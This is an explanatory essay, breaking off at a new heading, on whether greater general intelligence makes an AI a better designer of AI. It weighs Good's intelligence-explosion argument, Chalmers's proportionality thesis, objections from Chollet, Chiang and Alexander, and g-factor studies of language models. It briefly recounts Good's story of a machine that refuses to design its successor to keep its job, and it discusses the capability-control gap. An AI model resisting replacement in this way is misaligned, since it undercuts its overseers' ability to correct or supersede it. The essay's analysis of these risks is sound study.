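# Would a more generally intelligent AI be better at designing AI systems?

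## Good's argument and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name and its best-known form in the 1960s. His argument assumes that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better than people at building intelligent machines.

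That step now matters in practice because AI companies have begun using AI to build AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to CSET, some observers expect fully automated AI research to follow, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

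### The argument in steps

Good made the argument twice, first in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He argued that once someone has built a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then occur. In this version, the machine only has to be good enough at design.

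The famous version sets the bar much higher. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then needed only one more sentence to reach the explosion. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
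2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The second machine is a better designer again, so it can design a third that is better still, and so on.
6. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

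The first three steps are close to Good's own wording. The fourth comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that the machine can surpass itself only because its own designers were less able than it is. The fifth is also an addition, because Good left the repetition implicit, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Chalmers also added that the sequence continues only if each machine does what it is capable of doing, and that a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop it. Good had already considered motivation. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be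 the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

The argument assumes that "better" keeps the same meaning from step 4 to step 5. A machine can be better than its predecessor because it is cheaper, runs faster, or translates more languages, but the sequence continues only if it is also better at designing machines.

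Good's definition also compares the machine with any one person, but building an AI system today takes large teams. A machine that outdoes each member of a team might still not outdo the team as a whole, at least until its owners run many copies of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

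A third assumption is that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. Good was answering the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good gave no calculation for his guess.

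### What designing an AI system involves

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement somewhat as a child does. He thought its builders would find the right settings, and even the right design philosophy, through "speculation, theory, and experiment". This is a fair outline of current practice, although he was wrong about the date and nobody uses the miniature radio transmitters he suggested for connecting artificial neurons.

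Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers choose the network's structure, called its architecture, and supply a huge body of data. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the network's outputs move closer to a target, such as the actual next word in a passage of text. A second stage, post-training, uses examples and rewards to make the network follow instructions and work through problems. Both stages require vast amounts of compute, meaning calculation on specialised chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of the feedback loops in AI development, estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months.

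Designing an AI system therefore means arranging the conditions under which training produces good parameters. The work consists of a fairly definite list of tasks:

- **Data:** collecting, cleaning and selecting training material, and using existing models to generate more of it.
- **Architecture:** deciding how the parts of the network connect and how large each should be.
- **Training methods:** choosing the algorithms, targets and rewards that shape the parameters, in the main training run and in post-training.
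- **Code and infrastructure:** writing the software, keeping a training run going across many chips, and finding out why it has crashed.
- **Experiments:** trying a change on a small model before spending the compute for a large one.
- **Evaluation:** testing what a trained model can do and where it fails.
- **Direction:** working out what the results mean, which idea to try next and how to divide the available compute.

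*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training. Research covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and coming up with the next idea. A slightly different division, between implementation and research taste, is useful for judging AI systems because a system can be strong at one and weak at the other. Implementation is the part of research that consists of writing code, debugging and running experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from their results.

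Flashes of insight make up a small part of the list. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says ideas as important as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) arrive years apart. Anthropic has an interest in describing progress this way, because its products do the routine work well. But Genewein and colleagues also attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes.

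Genewein and colleagues' figures also show how much of AI progress lies outside the list. They break the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, into three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year. Spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms need about a third as much compute each year for the same result. The product is roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year, with considerable uncertainty about each factor.

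The tasks above directly affect only the algorithmic factor. Chip design is also an intellectual activity, and Good would certainly have counted it as designing machines, but it happens mostly at other companies, and Forethought notes that new designs take many months to turn into a stock of new chips. Building a new chip factory takes years. So even a brilliant designer of AI software still has to wait for hardware and pay for it.

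### General intelligence, design ability and self-improvement

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else has very little of it. Good's ultraintelligent machine is the extreme case, since it does well at every kind. Calling one system more intelligent than another assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, and Chalmers states that the argument in its usual form depends on this assumption.

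AI design ability is how well a person or system does the work that produces better AI systems: coming up with ideas, preparing data, writing code, and running and interpreting experiments. It is narrower than general intelligence but still broad, with tasks ranging from fixing a crashed training job to deciding what a lab should work on for the next year.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next. Writers differ on how much the AI must do before the term applies. Ord uses it very inclusively, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains fizzle out, and whether the AI modifies its own files or builds an entirely new system. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy,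 and says that no such system exists yet. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay based on interviews with 25 AI researchers, likewise has in mind an AI that can design the next, more powerful version of itself.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which capabilities rise very fast. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. For example, AI assistance could double the pace of research without speeding it up any further, which would still be recursive self-improvement in the broad sense.

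### Four claims

People who cite Good often move between four claims as though they were one:

1. A machine better than people at everything is better than people at AI design.
2. Of two systems, the more generally intelligent is usually the better AI designer.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in AI design ability.
4. The process repeats and accelerates.

Claim 1 follows from Good's definition if AI design is among the things at which the machine is better than people, and no experiment could add support. Testing the claim means examining its terms, specifically whether the tasks of AI design are all intellectual activities, and whether "better than people" means better than one person or better than a research organisation. The claim applies only to a machine that already excels at everything, so it gives no information about a system that is superb at mathematics, good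 at code and poor at judging which experiment to run.

Claim 2 covers systems of that uneven kind, and it does not follow from claim 1. An athlete who beats all rivals in every event of the decathlon must beat them at the javelin, but a decathlete who merely has a higher total than another may not throw the javelin further. Whether the higher scorer usually does is an empirical question, and so is whether claim 2 is true. For people, the relevant evidence is how well scores on broad mental tests predict achievement in science and engineering. For AI, it is whether models that score higher across many benchmarks also do better on real machine-learning problems. Claim 2 includes the word "usually", so one clever model that is a poor researcher would not refute it.

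The third claim, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, concerns how much design ability increases with intelligence. A correlation between the two is not enough to support it, because each increase in intelligence could bring a smaller improvement in design ability. Testing the claim would require measuring both on scales with meaningful units, then comparing the increases in each across a series of systems. The test therefore depends first on research into what intelligence tests and AI benchmarks measure, and only then on results about design.

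Claim 4 depends on conditions outside the designer: how long one round of improvement takes, how much compute the experiments need, and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If each generation of AI were proportionately better at design but had to wait for a new chip factory, progress would continue at the pace of construction work. A better designer would help with all of these constraints, but perhaps not enough. The evidence consists of historical records of research effort and results, measurements of how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies, and mathematical models of growth that combine the two.

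### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

The main concern is speed. If claims 2 to 4 are all true, every company that makes its models more generally capable is also shortening the time to the next advance. Ord argues that this would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the failures of intermediate systems. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term "capability-control gap" for the distance between what AI systems can do and what people can evaluate, monitor and interrupt. They add that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be.

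In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, identify three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks.

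## Does greater intelligence imply greater skill at design?

Good's inference from superior intelligence to superior design is valid, but only because he defines "ultraintelligent" to include skill at design. We can't conclude from his definition alone that anything fits it.

Chalmers's 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his singularity paper includes a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The first inference is as sound as Good's. But it is far from clear that we can train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI design may well differ from teaching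 on both points, but the difference would have to come from facts about machines, because the two arguments have the same form.

The argument therefore depends on whether anyone will build a machine that surpasses people at everything, including design. Suppose AI systems overtake people at one activity after another, and the last is deciding which experiment to run. The systems would then be better designers than people, but only because their builders had managed to give them that last skill. Good's definition also requires more than an intelligence explosion does. A machine that was better than every researcher at AI design but worse than many people at poetry would not be ultraintelligent, yet it could still design its successor.

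### Two systems with uneven abilities

Real systems are usually better than their rivals at some things and worse at others. Take ten abilities, each scored out of 100. System A scores 70 on all ten. System B scores 80 on nine of them and 40 on the tenth, which happens to be the one AI design needs most, say the ability to draw the right conclusion from an experiment. B's mean is 76 and A's is 70, so by an ordinary overall score B is the more intelligent system. Which of them designs better AI depends on how the abilities combine in the work:

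| How the abilities combine | A | B | Better designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten | 70 | 76 | B |
| Weighted average, half the weight on the tenth | 70 | 60 | A |
| The weakest ability limits the result | 70 | 40 | A |
| Ten steps that must all succeed, with scores as percentage chances | 2.8% | 5.4% | B |

With a weighted average, A is ahead once the tenth ability carries more than a quarter of the weight. But even a serious weakness does not always decide the comparison. In the last row, B fails more often at the tenth step, but its advantage on the other nine more than makes up for it.

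The comparative claim is safe when B is at least as good as A at every ability that design draws on, and better at some. B should then be at least as good a designer. Good's machine meets this condition when compared with people. Many pairs of systems don't, because each system is better at something, and an overall score hides this by ranking them anyway. Very uneven abilities are fairly unusual among people, because scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together (the pattern behind the g factor). Chalmers warns that such correlations need not hold across artificial systems.

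### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In his 2010 paper Chalmers tried to state Good's reasoning precisely enough that a sceptic would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

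1. There will be AI, within centuries. The brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution, which has no foresight, has also produced human-level intelligence already.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades. Chalmers expects AI to come from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. A learning algorithm is.
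3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades. The support for this premise is Good's argument.

To analyze the third premise, Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. From AI₁ on, each system creates one that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. The sequence continues only if a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can also create one significantly more intelligent than any its creator could have created. This is the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in the argument.

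Whether the thesis is true depends partly on how intelligence is measured. An argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore asks for a measure that fits ordinary judgements, and suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each system is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, 49 generations are enough to reach AI++. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system over that many generations.

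Chalmers lists several ways it could fail. Human intelligence may already be close to an upper limit. People may not be intelligent enough to create a system more intelligent than themselves. Returns may also diminish. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Or intelligence may correlate poorly with design ability, as it does in systems A and B.

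He finds the first two unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the ceiling, and because people already seem able to create systems that surpass them in capacities such as programming. He worries more about diminishing returns, but points out that small differences in design capacity among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

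The Turing example is weaker than it looks. Turing also had an unusual education, able colleagues and several decades of mathematical logic to build on, and the comparison does not separate their effects from those of his ability. The example also starts from differences in design capacity, so it does not show that greater intelligence leads to greater design capacity, which is the point in dispute.

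None of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis. In his reply, Chalmers called this a mild disappointment, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the thesis. Thorstad has since argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack support.

### A version that starts from design ability

For people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers offers a second version of the argument, which mentions only particular capacities that can be compared between systems. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself and some other capacity H that people care about.

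Let G(x) be how much of the capacity system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- G′(us) is greater than G(us), so people can create a system with more of G than they have themselves.
- Among the systems that descend from us, whenever a has more of G than b, the ratio G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).

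Suppose, for example, that people have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110. The new system has 1.1 times as much G as people, so by the second condition it can build a system with at least 1.1 times as much G as people can, which is at least 121. That successor can build one with at least 133, and the series grows without limit as long as the second condition holds.

The link to H can be much looser. Chalmers requires only that any level of H, however high, is reached at a high enough level of G. He suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

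Good started with a machine that is better at everything and inferred that it is better at design, whereas Chalmers starts with the ability to design and then asks whether other abilities improve with it. Neither the first condition nor the second is about general intelligence as such. A system that is excellent at AI research and mediocre elsewhere could satisfy both, while a system that improves across a wide range of tests would satisfy neither if the tests had little to do with building AI.

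The argument can then fail in a new way, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might explode without any gain in solving scientific or social problems, or in making peace. He answers that the designer need not have these other capacities itself, as long as it can create systems that have them. For example, it is not very plausible that good designers are happy, but somewhat more plausible that they could create happy systems. He still considers the strength of these correlations an open question.

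### Humans and chimpanzees

The most familiar evidence that greater intelligence brings greater skill at design is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, yet only humans build rockets. An observer who had seen only chimpanzees, and noticed that even the cleverest built no rockets, would have been wrong to conclude that no primate could ever walk on the Moon.

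Yudkowsky also concludes from the comparison that the range of human ability is no guide to what is possible beyond it, because all human brains follow nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than anyone else's or 10,000 times faster, so the fact that he did not take over the world is weak evidence about a machine with those advantages.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human ancestry to argue that gains in intelligence need not become drastically harder to achieve. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may differ from how hard it is for brains to improve machines.

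The main objection to the chimpanzee comparison is that much of humans' advantage in design comes from culture and accumulated knowledge. François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, asks readers to imagine a gifted person born 10,000 years ago. That person would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, met few intellectual challenges, and designed no machines in the modern sense. Most of the progress from there to rockets came after people already had roughly the brains they have now.

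One of Yudkowsky's own examples fits this objection. To show how capability can look like magic to those who lack it, he describes giving the design of a modern air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person could not recognise it as a way of cooling a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature depends on pressure. The large difference in capability between 1517 and 2017 is a difference in knowledge between people of the same species.

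Culture cannot be the whole explanation either. Captive chimpanzees live surrounded by human culture and do not learn engineering, so a brain that can absorb and extend a culture must also matter. The comparison supports the view that a very large advantage in general ability, combined with a long period of cultural accumulation, leads to a very large advantage in design. It gives little reason to think that an AI model that scores slightly higher than another on a broad test is slightly better at design, and it cannot show that design skill increases in proportion to general ability.

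The two factors are easier to combine for AI than they were for our ancestors. Replying in 2012 to commentators who stressed the body and culture, Chalmers said that builders can include both, for instance by placing an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems. Language models are trained on a large share of what people have written down, so they don't need to repeat 10,000 years of accumulating knowledge. But they still need whatever new knowledge the next design requires, and much of that can come only from experiments.

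### Does civilisation do the designing?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet extended the point about culture into a general argument against Good. He argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that every intelligent system is specialised for its own situation, such as being an octopus or being a human. He suggests that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days. On this view, improving a brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output.

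Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that most of those problems have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with two methods of predicting coin tosses. The first always assigns heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for any other. The second, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of heads so far and divides by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it assigns heads a chance of about two thirds. After a few hundred tosses of the 73% coin, it predicts nearly as well as the first method, and it also adapts to coins with any other bias.

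A person is more general still. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a person soon sees the pattern, while Laplace's rule keeps giving each side a probability of about a half. So one method can be more general than another in the actual world, even though none is best at every conceivable problem. This seems to answer the objection from the theorem, but it leaves open how much general ability matters for designing AI.

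Chollet also argues that a single human brain, on its own, cannot design an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He presents this as an empirical finding, because billions of people have lived and none has done so. If superhuman AI arrives, he says, civilisation as a whole will have created it, through countless people, books, computers and institutions. On this argument, a superhuman AI could not design its successor alone either.

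The count of billions is weak evidence, because nearly all of those people lived before computers existed and hardly any of them tried. The finding also covers only people working alone, and an AI company would not use its systems that way. Yudkowsky disputes the underlying principle that a single agent can never get significantly further on a problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, is a counterexample in chess, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero is one in Go. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and ended up far better than the best human players.

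Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the more general problems people solve, so he sees no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake human methods of reasoning and science in the same way. But Go is a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check success quickly and automatically, and AlphaGo Zero could play a vast number of games in three days. An AI researcher may have to wait months to learn whether a new training method works at full scale, and AlphaGo Zero could not have learned from self-play if each game had taken that long.

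Yudkowsky also cites a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated through an online forum and were led by four chess masters. He takes this to show that human brains combine badly, because they can exchange thoughts only through slow speech and writing. This is a fair point about chess, where every move has to fit a single plan, but AI development divides more easily into parts. Kasparov's own skill also drew on what he had learned from generations of earlier players.

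The disagreement is sharpest over whether brains limit progress in AI design at all. Chollet writes that they were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. With ordinary researchers and computers 1,000 times faster, he guesses at most 5-fold. He offers no data for either figure. Even so, the 50-fold figure implies that most of the extra thinking would be wasted without faster experiments.

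Chollet's argument works well against a machine that improves itself in isolation, but less well against many AI systems doing the jobs that people now do in a research organisation, with the same libraries, chips and colleagues. Those systems would be part of the civilisation that Chollet describes. He also does not object to machines that improve. According to The Decoder, his research lab Ndea aims to build AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up scientific progress.

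### Can a system design one more intelligent than itself?

Some critics go further than Chollet and claim that no designer can create something more intelligent than itself, whatever help it has. If they are right, the fourth step of Good's argument would fail even for a machine with perfect design skills.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang comes close to this view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a March 2021 essay in The New Yorker. If the explosion theory were right, he argues, a person with an IQ of 300 should be able to work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. He sees no reason to think intelligence works like that. He also doesn't accept that a brain or program contains hidden "intelligence knobs" that a clever enough person could find and turn without understanding the rest. He compares running a human-level AI programmer at 100 times human speed for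 a year to locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post written in reply, proposes smaller steps. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might not produce a pupil at 350, but a pupil at 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would reach 350. This works only if every step succeeds and the steps don't shrink too quickly. If each step is half the size of the last, as in the sequence of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the pupils never reach 350.

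The post's answer about knobs is better. Compute is one such knob. Developers have repeatedly improved neural networks by training them with more compute, without understanding the resulting networks. Chalmers had made a similar point in 2012 against the engineer Igor Aleksander, who held that designing a more intelligent system requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can take routes quite unlike the human one, so people who use them don't need a full theory of their own minds.

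Chiang does accept one kind of recursive self-improvement, the self-improvement of human civilisation as a whole. Another response to his essay, *Until Its Time Comes*, agrees, but objects that he wrongly pictures AI researchers as looking for a program that improves itself in isolation, when AI already develops together with the rest of civilisation. On this point Chiang's case has the same strength and limit as Chollet's.

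### Alexander's theorem

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that designers cannot create agents more intelligent than themselves. The argument concerns imaginary agents that have unlimited time to think, receive no outside information, and do nothing but list the facts they know.

Alexander measures such an agent by the size of the ordinal numbers it can name. Ordinals extend counting past infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Computer programs can serve as names. A program that prints nothing names 0, a program that prints only that program names 1, and a program that prints the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. In general, any program that prints only names is itself a name for the smallest ordinal above all those whose names it prints. An agent's intelligence is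 the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a name.

He then defines total endorsement. Agent A totally endorses agent B if A knows that everything B knows is true, and also knows the code that generates B's knowledge. The theorem states that if A totally endorses B, then A is more intelligent than B. The proof is short:

1. Since A knows B's code, A can find a program P that prints every name B knows to be a name.
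2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything P prints really is a name.
3. By the rule for names, A can conclude that P is a name too.
4. P names an ordinal above every ordinal that B can name, so A's intelligence is greater than B's.

To apply this to AI, Alexander assumes that a machine designing another machine knows the new machine's code and has made sure that the new machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer then totally endorses the new machine, so it must be the more intelligent of the two.

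A second result does not depend on accepting his measure of intelligence. There can be no infinite sequence of agents each of which totally endorses the next, because there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals. Finite chains are still possible, whether they last 49 generations or a million.

The idealisation matters most in the proof's first step, because only an agent with unlimited time can know everything a program will produce just by knowing its code. In practice, a program's designers can know all of its code and still lose to it. Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have worked out each of its moves by hand from the code, but not during a match. As Yudkowsky observes, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move would be at least as good at chess.

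The assumption of truthfulness also fails for present AI systems. Developers can copy every parameter of a neural network, but they have no proof that all its mathematical beliefs are true, and language models make mathematical mistakes. Developers therefore do not totally endorse their models in Alexander's sense, so the theorem does not apply to these systems.

Another difficulty is that a system may learn things after its designer has finished it. Alexander replies that one could tell the designer everything the system has observed so far. But this compares the system with a designer who has all of its experience, which is a much harder comparison than one with the designer who built it. He also admits an exception when two designers each write part of a program and keep their part secret from the other. Neither then knows the whole code, and the program may be more intelligent than both.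 He concludes, fairly, that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion".

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had similarly argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class, and so can never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that if humans belong to the ordinary class, so do mice, apes and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of it. By the same reasoning, any proof that defines intelligence in a special sense rules out an intelligence explosion only if building much better AI requires more intelligence in that sense.

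### Evolution as a designer

Evolution is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence can come only from something at least as intelligent. It produced human brains from ancestors that had no brains, through variation and natural selection, without foresight or understanding.

One can object that evolution is not a designer. Chalmers partly agrees, counting evolution as at most an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. So evolution does not refute the narrow claim that no agent can deliberately plan a mind greater than its own. But developers do not plan a neural network's parameters either. Training sets them, and in this respect it resembles evolution more than deliberate planning.

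A more serious worry is that evolution may have produced intelligence by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in their commentary on Chalmers, pointed out that intelligence may be extraordinarily hard to evolve and may have appeared only a very few times in the universe. Intelligent beings anywhere would find that evolution had succeeded in their own case, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Octopuses evolved intelligence separately, which is some evidence that it does, though Shulman and Bostrom do not consider the matter clear-cut. Chalmers accepted enough of this to rely less on the evolutionary argument than on brain emulation in his case that people can build AI.

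One success, however improbable, is enough to refute the impossibility claim, because it shows that an unintelligent process can produce intelligence. Luck affects only how much time and how many attempts a similar process would need.

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce its designs. Human engineers work much faster, and they can reach designs that natural selection never found, such as steel frames, because they do not have to get there through small changes that are each beneficial. This suggests that intelligence reduces the number of trials a designer needs. But an unintelligent process with many trials can still produce better designs than an intelligent one with few, and every trial in AI research uses compute.

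## Whether general intelligence is one ability, in people and in AI models

The claim that a more generally intelligent system is usually better at designing AI assumes that we can tell which of two systems is more intelligent. When their abilities are uneven, the answer depends on how we define intelligence and how we test for it. Psychologists have argued about both for more than a century, and several groups now apply their methods to AI models.

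### Three definitions

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The g factor is the statistical factor that accounts for these positive correlations. A correlation (r) is 0 when two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that human mental tests correlate with one another at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that g accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, a measure of how widely scores differ. Because g describes differences within a group, a single machine with nothing to compare it with would have no g score.

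Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that does apply to a single agent. It adds up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score. An AI lab takes far more bits to describe than a simple game and so counts for far less, which means an agent could score highly and still be poor at designing AI.

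In 2019, two years after his essay against the intelligence explosion, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system knows at the start and how much practice it gets. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without giving a model any general ability to reason.

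These definitions can rank two systems differently. Suppose one model has trained on millions of research problems and does routine research very well, while another has seen little research but can learn a new field from a few examples. The first has better benchmark scores, but the second is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. The first is probably the better AI designer today, though the second might overtake it if the next advance requires a new kind of work. Most of the data on AI models are benchmark scores, which suit the psychologists' approach best.

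### How to extract a general factor

Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, and four of the tests are enough for a small example. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The second test has multiple-choice questions on European history. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems with several steps, and the fourth is a mathematics test that includes algebra and statistics. Their scores correlate as follows:

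| | HellaSwag | European history | GSM8K | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| European history | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. The simplest way to summarise it is principal component analysis:

1. Rescale the scores on each test to have a variance of 1. The four tests then have a total variance of 4.
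2. Find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first principal component.
3. Divide its variance by 4 to get the share that it accounts for.
4. Repeat the search for further weighted sums that have no correlation with the earlier ones.

The first component weights the four tests nearly equally here, from 0.47 for HellaSwag to 0.52 for European history. Its variance is about 3.1, or 78% of the total. The second component accounts for about an eighth of the total and contrasts HellaSwag and history with the two mathematical tests. So the models differ mostly in how well they do across all four tests, and less in whether they lean towards language or mathematics.

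The 78% depends partly on the small number of tests. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 62.5% for four tests but only 51% for forty, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. The percentage also depends on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, including errors that come from the odd wording of a single test. Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates such errors from the shared variance.

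### What a general factor leaves open about causes

Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistical regularity and g as a single mental cause of that regularity. The regularity is well established, but it doesn't prove that a single cause exists.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If the mind consisted of 100 small, independent abilities, and each test drew equally on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 abilities and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. This is close to the correlation between real tests in people, yet none of the 100 abilities is general. Other theories also explain the general factor without a general ability. In one, separate abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In another, different tests use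 some of the same mental processes.

The cause matters little for predicting test scores, but much more for improving a system. If a single ability underlies performance on all tasks, increasing it will also increase skill at AI design. If Thomson's account is right, training ten of the small abilities helps only with tasks that use them, and AI design may depend on others.

### Do more intelligent people make better scientists?

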